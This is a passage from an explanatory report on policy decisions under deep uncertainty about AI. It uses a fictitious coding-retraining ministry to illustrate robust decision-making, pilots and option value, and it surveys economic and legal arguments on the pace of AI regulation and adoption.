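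Planners might avoid this by counting sets of odds instead of scenarios, and preferring the option whose expected value is satisfactory under most of the odds the evidence allows. But to define "most", they also have to decide how much weight each set of odds gets. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of fast progress at 20% and another at 60%. If the ministry gives them equal weight, it seems to have settled on 40%, the kind of single estimate it was trying to avoid.

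Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer, though they are not sure it will persuade people. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is incomplete, even an ideally rational person would have no exact odds. Here, such a person would hold the whole range from 20% to 60%. The advisers' figures would then not be rival guesses at one correct number, and weights on them would not be probabilities. Writers on deep uncertainty make this answer harder to use when they call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The answer also doesn't help planners who count scenarios, because exactly one scenario will come true.

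The case for robustness is that relying on a best guess can go wrong. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not fix the odds, but advises governments to estimate them as well as they can and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad describe the worry that a policy chosen this way may be terrible on other odds that fit the evidence equally well, and that it seems unwise to ignore those odds.

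They also use voting theory to explain why planners should want a satisfactory result in many scenarios rather than the best result in many scenarios. If each scenario counts as one vote for the option that does best in it, the coding course beats wage insurance two to one. But if the ministry lists two nearly identical coding courses, one slightly better in the slow scenario and the other in the steady one, each gets one vote and ties with wage insurance. If each scenario instead counts as a vote for every option that meets a fixed standard, splitting an option in two does no harm. This is useful for policy because officials can always divide a programme into several versions.

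The argument only works if the standard is fixed. Lempert and colleagues, who developed RAND's method for robust decisions, define a robust strategy as one with small regret, partly because decision-makers do not want their choice to look foolish afterwards beside the alternatives. In an earlier working paper, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) reject this kind of standard because adding an option that fails it can change which other options pass. For example, if the ministry approves any option whose regret never exceeds £7,000, both the coding course and the mix pass, but once the college offers its degree, only the coding course does. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a catastrophe would be just as bad if nothing could have prevented it. They leave the wider question open, since some voting methods need no standard and might be better still.

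### Which rule a government can defend

Expected value is easiest to defend when it favours the same policy under every set of odds that a competent adviser would support. It is also reasonable for a government with many programmes whose risks are unrelated, because gains on some will offset losses on others. But the risks of coding reskilling may be related to others the government faces, since the fast AI progress that makes a coding course less useful might also raise spending on unemployment benefits and cut income tax receipts.

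Sunstein draws the conditions for maximin from the philosopher John Rawls. The odds must be unavailable, the chooser must care little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes the chooser could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. The ministry meets the condition about odds, and its fast scenario is realistic, but it does not meet the other two conditions. A gain of £14,000 a person is too large to give up lightly, and a state can survive a loss of £2,000 a person. A trainee with no savings is closer to meeting all of the conditions. The ministry could reasonably use maximin to decide what income to guarantee people while they train, and another rule to decide what to teach them.

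Sunstein's more general advice is to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what avoiding it would cost. Moving from the coding course to the mix gains £3,500 a person in the fast scenario but loses £6,500 in the slow one and £500 in the steady one. Ministers can discuss whether that trade is worthwhile without agreeing on any odds.

Minimax regret appeals to public bodies because it is a clear procedure that needs no probabilities, as Anderson and Zachary explain. Officials' decisions can make or ruin individual firms, so officials have reason to avoid any suspicion that they picked odds that favour one firm. The rule doesn't protect them from that suspicion if bidders can add options to the list or if officials choose the scenarios after seeing the results. A ministry that uses the rule should fix and publish its lists of options and scenarios in advance,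 then report how the result changes when it removes each item. Such a report would show ministers that the case for the mix depends on treating slow progress as plausible and on being willing to consider wage insurance by itself.

Satisficing is defensible when the standard comes from outside the decision, such as a treasury rule that benefits must exceed costs by a set margin. The ministry then needs another way to choose among the options that pass. Wage insurance and the mix pass the £1,000 standard, and equal odds, maximin and minimax regret all favour the mix. Agreement among the three is stronger support than any single rule gives, but the result for the mix also depends on the slow scenario, without which all three favour wage insurance. It depends on a few guessed values of *d* as well, so analysts often go on to test a policy against thousands of combinations of assumptions.

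## Robust decision-making: testing one policy against thousands of futures

*Robust decision-making* (RDM), a method from RAND, replaces the ministry's three scenarios with hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Analysts simulate a proposed policy under every combination, look for what the failures have in common, and then change the policy so that it fails less often. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this running the analysis "backward". People usually agree on a forecast first and then choose a policy to suit it, but they often get stuck arguing over the forecast or trust it too much.

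Robust decision-making (RDM) owes something to an argument at RAND about computer war games. In April 1982, a British task force set out on the two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands. Everyone knew what forces each side had, so sceptics at RAND challenged the colleagues who built combat simulations to use them to predict the battle. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth if it came from models whose predictions nobody trusted. Proponents of RDM reply that a model too poor to predict the future can still show which assumptions a plan depends on.

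### Framing the decision

Officials, analysts and the people a policy affects first agree on four lists: the uncertainties outside their control, the policy levers available to them, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures of success. For the ministry's coding course, the lists might look like this.

| Element | In the coding course |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | First-year earnings gain *g*; share of the gain lost each year *d* |
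| Levers | Length and cost of the course, who gets a place, whether to add wage insurance |
| Relationships | Net value = *g*/(*r* + *d*) − *C* |
| Measure of success | Net value per person of at least zero |

Most real studies represent the relationships with a large simulation rather than a one-line model. People can also disagree about which measures to use. A trade union might want to count the trainees who end up worse off, while the finance ministry might prefer to limit regret, the shortfall against the best available policy. Analysts can record all these measures in the same set of runs.

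### Finding where the policy fails

Suppose the analysts try ten values of the first-year gain, from £800 to £2,600 in steps of £200, and ten values of the yearly loss, from 5% to 50% in steps of five points. They run all 100 combinations, keeping the cost at £6,000 and the discount rate at 4%, and the course loses money in 57 of them. That count depends on which values the analysts chose to try, so it is not a probability.

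With two uncertainties, they could plot the failures on a chart and see the pattern. With 20 they could not, so they use *scenario discovery*, a search for a few simple conditions that describe most of the failures. The conditions form a "box", such as "the yearly loss is at least 30%". Two measures show how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

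A box with low coverage misses many of the futures in which the policy fails, while a box with low density includes many in which it doesn't.

The patient rule induction method is a common algorithm for the search. It starts with a box that holds every run, so coverage is 100% and density is 57%. It then tests removing a thin slice from each side of the box and makes the cut that raises density most. In the ministry's runs, removing the lowest yearly loss (5%) discards ten runs and no failures, which raises density to 63%. Removing the highest gain (£2,600) would discard three failures and seven successes, raising density only to 60%, so the algorithm cuts on the yearly loss. It repeats the step on the smaller box, cutting on the yearly loss each time, until only failures remain.

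The analysts then choose one of the boxes along the way, or add a condition by hand.

| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss of 20% or more | 70 | 54 | 95% | 77% |
| Yearly loss of 30% or more | 50 | 45 | 79% | 90% |
| Yearly loss of 40% or more | 30 | 30 | 53% | 100% |
| Yearly loss of 30% or more, gain of £2,000 or less | 35 | 35 | 61% | 100% |

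The last box captures more of the failures than the third at the same density, but it takes two conditions to describe. The second box is probably best for a meeting of ministers because it can be described in one sentence, accounts for about four in five failures, and is wrong in about one run in ten.

### Turning a question about AI into one about pay

The ministry's formula is simple enough to find the edge of the failures exactly. The course loses money when *g*/(*r* + *d*) is less than *C*, which rearranges to:

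*d* > *g*/*C* − *r*

At a first-year gain of £2,000, the limit is 2,000/6,000 − 0.04, or about 29% a year. At £1,200 it is 16%.

Officials who cannot agree on how fast AI will progress can instead discuss whether the skill could lose more than 29% of its value every year. At that rate, the £2,000 gain would fall to £1,000 after two years and about £350 after five. This would require roughly a fifth of graduates to leave programming each year while the pay advantage of those who stayed shrank by 12% a year. Recruiters and former trainees can help judge whether that is likely, even though they do not know when human-level AI will arrive. An adviser who expects human-level AI by 2030 but thinks employers will be slow to reorganise could put the annual loss at 20%, and would then support the course alongside a colleague who does not expect it before 2050.

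AI could also make the course fail without eroding anybody's skills. Suppose that 40% of trainees get programming jobs and each gains £5,000 a year, which gives the average of £2,000. If employers take on fewer beginners and the share drops to 24%, the average falls to £1,200 and the limit falls to a loss of 16% a year, the rate in the steady scenario. With the 31% success rate of England's digital bootcamps in 2023–24, which also counts promotions, the limit would be 22%. So the ministry should worry at least as much about whether graduates get a first job as about how long their skills last.

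A ministry could measure how much of their pay gain graduates lose each year by comparing their pay with that of similar people who missed a place, one year and three years after the course. If the gain had halved between the two dates, the course would be at its limit. But AI could change the rate of loss for later graduates.

The limit also depends on the standard. If the treasury required a net value of £1,000 a person, the course would meet that standard only if the loss were no more than 25% a year.

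Analysts can also apply breakeven analysis to these conditions. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, a study of the Port of Los Angeles, does this for an investment in flood protection. The analysts described the conditions in which the investment would pass a cost-benefit test, then worked out how probable those conditions had to be, before turning to the scientific evidence. A conventional analysis with full probabilities gave the port similar advice. RDM will often lead to the same advice as older methods, and in those cases it helps by showing which uncertainties deserve more research.

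### Revising the policy and showing the trade-offs

Once analysts know why a policy fails, they look for changes that would help in those conditions, then run the new version through the same futures. If the ministry could cut the cost of its course from £6,000 to £4,000 without changing the gain, the failures would fall from 57 runs to 28, and the course would break even in the fast scenario.

But a cheaper course would probably teach less. If a shorter course cut every first-year gain by a quarter, there would be 50 failures, only seven fewer than before. The short course would be worth £1,000 more per person than the full one in the fast scenario, £500 less in the steady one and £3,000 less in the slow one. The analysts' job ends with showing ministers this trade-off, because RDM has no rule for weighing a gain in one future against a loss in another.

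The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves a fast-growing region of southern California, went through the same cycle with a real plan. In 2005 it decided to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, without considering climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested the plan against 200 combinations of climate, costs and success in carrying it out. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, which happened in about 120 cases. Of the six uncertainties, three together explained the failures: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less water soaking into the aquifers, and a larger climate effect on imported water than the agency had expected.

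The agency then compared ways to strengthen the plan. One version kept the same first steps but added a check of supply against demand every five years, with further action if the gap grew too large. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also added more recycling and stored surplus water for dry years, which cut them to 25. A longer list of early investments would have removed nearly all of the failures but been harder to carry out. Lempert and colleagues report that the agency's customers supported the chosen plan even when they doubted climate change. That is plausible, because they could accept that a dry spell would be expensive without accepting any view of its cause.

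### The Colorado River

The most ambitious use of the method was in a study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest. In 2010 the seven states that share the river and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that helps run its dams, began to study whether it could meet demand until 2060. RAND tried out RDM for the bureau, which then adopted it for the study.

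The analysts assembled 1,959 possible sequences of river flow. Some came from measurements and evidence of ancient climates, others from climate models. They combined these with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate to make 23,508 futures. The bureau's model simulated the river and its 12 main reservoirs month by month in each future. Tests of success included whether enough water passed from the upper states to the lower ones and whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet.

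Scenario discovery found that the lower states were at risk if the river's average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was also an eight-year drought in which the average stayed below 13 million. Such conditions already appeared in the historical record, so people could take them seriously without relying on a climate model.

The states then put together four packages of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and farm conservation. In each simulated future, the model added measures from a package only as reservoir levels and recent flows fell below set thresholds. In the futures where supply declined, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year but protected the lake less well. Carrying on as before led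 to the largest regrets in dry futures, and building everything at once led to the largest regrets in wet ones.

The states adopted measures that caused little regret in any of the futures. But a later analysis found many futures in which none of the packages would be enough. If the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30% or more, the states would need bolder steps such as water markets or new pricing. A study can test only the options included in it, and stress tests are useful partly because they show when more options are needed.

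### When the uncertainty is how people will behave

The Colorado study is an encouraging precedent, but it addressed an easier problem, because hydrologists understand rivers far better than economists understand how firms will use AI. A closer parallel is the American debate over terrorism insurance. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In 2002 Congress promised to compensate insurers for very large losses if they offered the cover again. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, members of Congress wanted to know whether it cost taxpayers money or saved it.

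RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs, as Lempert and colleagues explain. Two assumptions best distinguished the runs in which the law saved money from those in which it cost money. These were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of 2001, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had both concluded that the law would cost money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing after a disaster. Under almost any other assumption, the law saved money.

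Nobody could predict what a future Congress would do, but members could judge whether it would really refuse all help. Congress renewed the law. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though they worked for the organisation that produced it and Congress had other reasons to renew. Similarly, a ministry's forecasters may have fixed an assumption about employers, for example that they will keep hiring beginners at the current rate, without noticing how much the result depends on it.

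### How far the method has reached AI policy

No published study appears to have applied the full robust decision-making (RDM) method to a jobs or retraining policy with AI progress among the uncertainties. Existing work on AI applies parts of RDM to crises and institutional rules.

The most developed example is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which tries to work out what a government must be able to do in an AI emergency without guessing which emergency will come. It considers four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, it looks for a scenario at every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. This is meant to stop the list from leaning towards whatever worried its writers most. In an earlier American set of 15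 planning scenarios for national emergencies, for example, 12 involved terrorism.

The team then rated government capabilities against each scenario, scoring whether the capability applied, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it was and what side effects it had. They ranked the capabilities under several decision rules, and most rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries close to the top. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop the crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use. Agreement among the other rules would let a government start preparing before it decided how much risk to accept, but that agreement may not hold up, because the team rated only 13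 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they call the ranking tentative. They also used their own ratings instead of a simulation, so the exercise cannot find a failure that they did not think of.

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios, making 75 cases. For each case, it checked whether the documents identified a responsible person, criteria to apply and a procedure to follow. The documents settled six cases outright, gave someone structured discretion in 14, and left the outcome unclear in 55. They offered a workable route in 16 of the 25 cases where AI assisted a person, in four where a person delegated a task to AI, and in none where AI acted on its own. The rules usually named someone responsible but did not give that person a basis for deciding.

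Poudyal did all of the coding himself, and informal practice may fill some of the gaps. Even so, a retraining ministry could use the same design to check its contracts with course providers against cases in which AI does a little, then much, then nearly all of a beginner's job. Because Poudyal's steps are ordered by how much AI does, they can be used to find the point at which rules stop working, but not how much harm follows. RDM uses a model to estimate that harm.

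AI laboratories have published policies that list the safeguards they will add when their systems reach certain dangerous abilities. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies work within one company but barely cover how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. It recommends the kind of stress test that RDM uses, though nobody has yet run one for this purpose, along with a public registry where laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses to specified scenarios.

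Uptake has been slow in other fields too. *Lost in Projection*, a review of climate risk assessments, found only two (8.3%) that showed how to carry deep uncertainty through to decisions, even though these methods are most established in that field. In energy planning, *The French nuclear bet* (Perrier, 2017) applied RDM to the choice of which of France's 58 ageing reactors to refurbish, given uncertain costs, electricity demand and carbon prices. Analysts in both fields already had working models, but anyone applying RDM to AI and jobs would have to build one first.

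### Whether thousands of runs can repeat one mistake

The main objection to using robust decision-making (RDM) here is that no one has validated a model that links AI progress to jobs. If the model is wrong, running it 10,000 times won't correct the error. The number of runs may even make things worse, because an official who would question one forecast may be impressed by a large database.

The ministry's own formula shows how this can happen, because its constant yearly loss does not fit the case left out of the three scenarios, in which firms are slow to adopt very capable AI. Suppose graduates in that case keep the full £2,000 gain for three years and then lose all of it. Those three years of gains are worth about £5,550 today, less than the £6,000 cost, so the course fails. No value of *d* describes that future, and checks on pay after one year and three years would find no drop in the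 gain.

The formula also counts only the trainees. If half of the programming jobs they take would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers who would gain just as much, the gain to the country falls from £2,000 to £1,000 a person, and the yearly loss the policy can withstand drops from 29% to 13%. The analysts will miss this, however many values of *g* and *d* they try, unless somebody asks who else wanted the jobs.

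Defenders of RDM reply that analysts should treat the choice of model as one more uncertainty. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* likewise describes RDM as a procedure for exploring what many plausible models imply. The ministry could run the coding course through a model of steady decline, a model of sudden collapse, and versions of each that allow for displaced jobseekers. It would then look for conditions that predict failure in all of them. Here, the course fails to cover its cost in every model if a graduate's career gains, after discounting, are worth less than three times the first year's gain. Officials can discuss whether the gains will reach that level without choosing between the models.

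Defenders also point out that the results are conditions, not predictions. "The course fails if the gain halves within two years" can be true even if nobody knows whether the gain will halve. Such a statement is also easier to check than a forecast, because an economist who disagrees can find the exact step in the argument that seems wrong. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as managing uncertainty through the choice of action, without relying on science to remove it first.

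These replies are good but incomplete, because rival models can share the same gap. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Running an influenza model more times would not have supplied that missing fact. Similarly, a finding of the form "the course fails if" is only as reliable as the model that links the condition to the failure. Such findings don't require predicting AI, but they still require understanding how wages work.

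Analysts can discard models that do not fit the past, but many may remain. In an early RAND study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, researchers kept only versions of their model that reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. That left 1,611 versions, whose projections of emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. There are about four years of data on AI's effect on programming jobs, and interest rates and tax rules also changed in that time, so far more models would fit.

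The ministry can still reduce the risk that all its models share a mistake, mainly by choosing who helps to build them. Employers, recent graduates and rejected applicants who help to draw up the first four lists may notice that the calculations leave out displaced jobseekers, an omission that an analyst would not find by running the models 10,000 times. The ministry can also keep a separate list of effects that no model includes, and work out how large each would have to be to reverse the decision. If only a very large effect would reverse it, the decision is more reliable than the models used to reach it.

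## When to commit, when to pilot and when to wait

A ministry that is unsure how AI will affect coding jobs might make a better decision if it waits a year, because by then it will have seen how far AI has advanced and whether employers still hire beginner programmers. But people who have lost their jobs would go without training in the meantime.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the basic argument for waiting in a 1974 paper about preserving wilderness. A government can leave a valley alone and build there later, but it cannot bring the wilderness back after building. If it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, the case for leaving it alone is stronger than a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, even if the government does not mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called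 it the irreversibility effect. Economists call the gain from learning before committing *quasi-option value*.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the argument to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Pindyck had explained in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms usually cannot recover what they spend on an investment but can often delay it until they know more about prices and costs. A firm may therefore do better to wait a year before deciding whether to build a factory that looks only just profitable today.

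The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for this kind of value. The decision must be costly to undo, as when an owner buys fishing boats that have no other use. Its results must be uncertain, and the decision-maker must have a chance to learn something before choosing again. If any of these conditions is missing, delay only postpones the benefits.

Places on coding courses meet the first two conditions, since a ministry cannot undo a finished course and the return on it depends on how AI progresses. Whether they meet the third depends on what the ministry can learn while it waits.

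### Training 100 people first

Suppose the fictitious ministry has 1,000 coding places to fund. If it trains everyone now, the programme is worth £14 million in the slow scenario, £4 million in the steady one and −£2 million in the fast one. It could instead train 100 people now and decide about the other 900 in a year. Each of those 900 places would then be worth 10% less, because the gains come later and some people spend longer out of work.

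In the slow scenario, the first 100 places are worth £1.4 million and the other 900 are worth 900 × £14,000 × 0.9 = £11.34 million, for a total of £12.74 million. In the fast scenario, the ministry stops when it sees that the course loses money, so it loses only £0.2 million on the first 100 places.

| Net value, £ million | Slow | Steady | Fast | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train all 1,000 now | 14.00 | 4.00 | −2.00 | 5.33 |
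| Train 100 now and the rest in a year, if worthwhile | 12.74 | 3.64 | −0.20 | 5.39 |
| Train 100 now and the rest in a year, regardless | 12.74 | 3.64 | −1.82 | 4.85 |
| Train nobody now and all 1,000 in a year, if worthwhile | 12.60 | 3.60 | 0.00 | 5.40 |

At equal odds, the pilot is worth about £60,000 more than full commitment, which is very little for a programme this size. If the ministry learns nothing during the year and trains everyone anyway, the pilot is £480,000 worse than committing at the start, because it has only delayed the places it held back.

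*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two meanings of "option value". Arrow and Fisher's is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to hold back, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of holding back. In the ministry's case, the first is £540,000 (£5.39 million minus £4.85 million) and the second is £60,000. The first figure leaves out the cost of delay, so it overstates the benefit of a pilot.

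The pilot's lead is so narrow that small changes in the assumptions reverse it. If the year's delay reduces the value of the later places by more than 11%, committing now is better. If the slow and steady scenarios are equally likely, the pilot is better only if the chance of the fast scenario is above 31%. An adviser who puts that chance at 20% and one who puts it at 40% would disagree about whether to run a pilot.

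The pilot looks much better if the ministry has another good use for the money. In the fast scenario, wage insurance is worth £5,000 a person. If the ministry switches the other 900 people to wage insurance when it sees fast progress, and again loses 10% of the value to delay, the pilot yields £3.85 million in that scenario instead of −£0.2 million. Its average rises to £6.74 million, which is £1.41 million better than committing. Most of the value of waiting therefore comes from having a good alternative ready.

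### What the year has to teach

These figures assume that after a year the ministry knows which scenario it is in. If the pilot instead lets it detect fast progress only some of the time, and it otherwise goes ahead with all the places, the pilot may not be worthwhile. When the ministry's only alternative is to stop, it must detect fast progress about eight times in nine for the pilot to be worthwhile, but one time in four is enough if it can switch to wage insurance.

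Being right eight times in nine is a demanding standard for a pilot with 100 trainees. In the ministry's formula, the first year's gain is £2,000 in all three scenarios. The gains first differ in the second year, when they would be £1,880, £1,680 or £1,080, so a ministry that waits one year would not yet have seen the difference.

The ministry could learn more from people who took similar courses two or three years ago, and from data on hiring and AI progress, but it would get this evidence without a pilot. That is why waiting without training anyone ranks slightly ahead in the table, at £5.40 million. The pilot is worth running only if it teaches the ministry something it could not learn while waiting.

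In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), the venture capital investor Gaurav Tewari models this comparison for firms deciding whether to install AI. A firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Its yearly surplus is its own capability multiplied by the quality of the AI available, and full deployment has a fixed cost. Waiting lets the firm see how good AI becomes, but its own capability stays the same. A pilot costs a little and raises that capability, so the firm can make better use of later AI.

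In the model's example, a firm's capability is 0.8 and deployment costs 2. If AI quality turns out to be 2, the surplus is 1.6 and the firm doesn't deploy. A pilot that raises its capability to 1.2 lifts the surplus to 2.4, so the firm deploys and gains 0.4 before the cost of the pilot. A pilot is therefore better than waiting exactly when the expected value of such improvements is greater than the pilot's cost. Greater uncertainty about AI raises the value of waiting and piloting, but not of deploying now, because a firm that waits or pilots can still decline to deploy if AI quality turns out to be low.

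Tewari's figures are illustrative, he assumes that the amount learned from a pilot is known in advance, and his firm may hold investments that the subject affects. A ministry can still use his test of a good pilot, which is whether its lessons will apply after the technology changes. Finding out which employers hire career-changers and which applicants finish the course would help with whatever the ministry teaches next, while finding out that trainees can master this year's coding tools would be of little use in two years. He also warns that a pilot with no rule for expanding or stopping can become a permanent expense.

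A pilot of 100 could answer one such question quite well. Suppose the ministry wants to know whether 40% of trainees find programming jobs or only 24%. If it takes a result above 32% to mean 40%, and a result below 32% to mean 24%, a pilot of that size will lead it to the wrong conclusion about one time in 25. The pilot cannot show whether the trainees would have found those jobs anyway, unless the ministry chooses the 100 by lottery from all 1,000 applicants and follows both groups. MDRC did this in WorkAdvance, but England's evaluation of its bootcamps did not. The delay is useful here because the 900 people still waiting form the comparison group.

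Differences in pay are harder to detect. If applicants' yearly earnings have a standard deviation of £12,000, comparing 100 trainees with 900 people waiting gives a standard error of about £1,270, so a true gain of £2,000 could easily go undetected. With 300 trainees and 700 people waiting, the standard error falls to about £830, which is probably small enough. At equal odds, each extra place costs the ministry £67 on average, so the larger pilot costs about £13,000 more, though it would lose another £400,000 in the fast scenario. The right size for a pilot depends more on how many people are needed to detect an effect than on a wish to start small.

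### The same argument about AI rules

Legislators have the same choice to make about AI itself, and rules that slow its adoption would help programming skills keep their value for longer. Economists and lawyers have used option value to support both quick adoption and slow adoption.

In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues against passing AI laws yet. He says regulators hold an option, as a firm does, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise. A rule written too early may be wrong, and it uses up the option. His argument assumes that existing law is adequate in the meantime. He points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI, as well as consumer protection and product recall powers. He also holds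 that for the gravest risks, detecting trouble matters more than preventing it, which assumes that harms will become visible in time for a government to respond. He concedes that keeping the regulator's option open creates uncertainty for companies that use the technology.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot go back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Before any disaster, a sector should switch only when:

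yearly gain from switching > chance of disaster that year × chance of being unable to go back × loss if stuck

Society learns about the risk simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In the paper's example, people start out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen, and one that does happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. Their estimate falls only to 19.2% after one year without a disaster, and to about 8% after 20 years. The best path is therefore to adopt the new technology slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if it makes output grow at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it makes output grow at 3.8%.

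Faster progress delays adoption in this model because it makes the loss larger. With a discount rate of 4%, damage that grows at 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first year's amount. If it grows at 3.8%, the multiple is 500. Faster progress also puts more of the technology's benefits further in the future, so a few years' delay matters less. Acemoglu and Lensman show that this result depends on large damages. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster progress should speed up adoption, though adoption should still be gradual.

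Joshua Gans, also an economist, changed the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, a harm comes to light only if people are using the technology, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to find the harm. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first of two periods, sees whether harm appears, and then chooses again.

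Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and damage of 3 if AI is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 35%, and a gain in the second period counts for 0.9 of a gain in the first. Without learning, adoption is not worthwhile, because its expected value is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05. But if the planner adopts everywhere and can reverse it, the first period shows whether AI is harmful. The 65% chance of a benefit in the second period is worth 0.585, which outweighs the expected loss of 0.05 in the first, so the planner should adopt everywhere at once. If the planner cannot reverse adoption, the best choice is to adopt in about 46% of uses, which limits the damage but still gives a fair chance of finding it. If learning comes with time, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the planner should adopt nowhere in the first period and wait to see whether AI is harmful.

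| | Planner can reverse adoption | Planner cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning requires adoption | Adopt everywhere now | Adopt in 46% of uses now |
| Learning comes with time | Wait | Wait |

Given the same benefits, harms and odds, the two models' advice ranges from full adoption to none. They differ mainly in whether they assume society has to use AI to learn what it does. Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had already assumed information arrives with time, whether or not the government developed the valley in their example. That assumption makes sense for a wilderness, because people can study its value without building on it.

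For AI, the answer probably depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratories can test many products before release, as they do with medicines, and calls this "lab learning". But he doubts that it can predict how people will change their behaviour once a technology is widely used, as when students stop making an effort because AI can write their essays. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they suggest studying learning from early use in later work. A laboratory could test whether a model helps people write computer viruses, but not whether software firms will stop training beginners.

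Rinehart advises regulators to wait while adoption goes ahead, so they would learn much as Gans's planner does. He also worries about laws that governments cannot easily correct, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman worry about technology that society cannot easily withdraw. Their example is secondary schools, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it is clear that they harm learning. If both worries are justified, delaying either regulation or adoption has a drawback.

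Piloting the technology itself is a possible compromise. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either allow an AI system's release or require a test on a limited number of users, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. They prefer this rule to a tax because they assume that developers expect less harm than the public does and that the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs. Financial regulators already work in a similar way. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on a few customers, and more than 50 regulators have followed. As with the coding pilot, a test makes sense when uncertainty is high and the regulator can still reverse course.

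### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI say they think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend as much as they can on being ready to regulate. Rinehart's regulators keep the option to regulate later by doing little, whereas Winter and Bullock argue that a government without staff, information or legal authority doesn't really have that option.

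They rest the case on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility, within ten years, of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- People are profoundly uncertain about what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will follow, and how best to manage them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
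- The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

The fourth matters most to the argument, because a government that could hire experts and set up testing within weeks would lose little by waiting.

Most of the proposed measures concern information. Companies would publish their safety policies and give more sensitive details to a government office in confidence. An abandoned American rule of this kind would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Independent auditors would later check whether companies followed their policies. Employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection even when nobody had broken a law. Agencies and allied governments would share what they learned.

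Other measures would build the state's own abilities. Governments would test advanced models, set security standards to stop foreign states from stealing them, and pay more for experts. They could also keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. The authors note that Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they think even Britain's funding is far too low.

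They also want rules that are easy to update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending under $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have revised the threshold much faster than the legislature could have passed another bill. For the same reason, they oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. The US Senate removed such a ban from a 2025 bill by 99 votes to 1.

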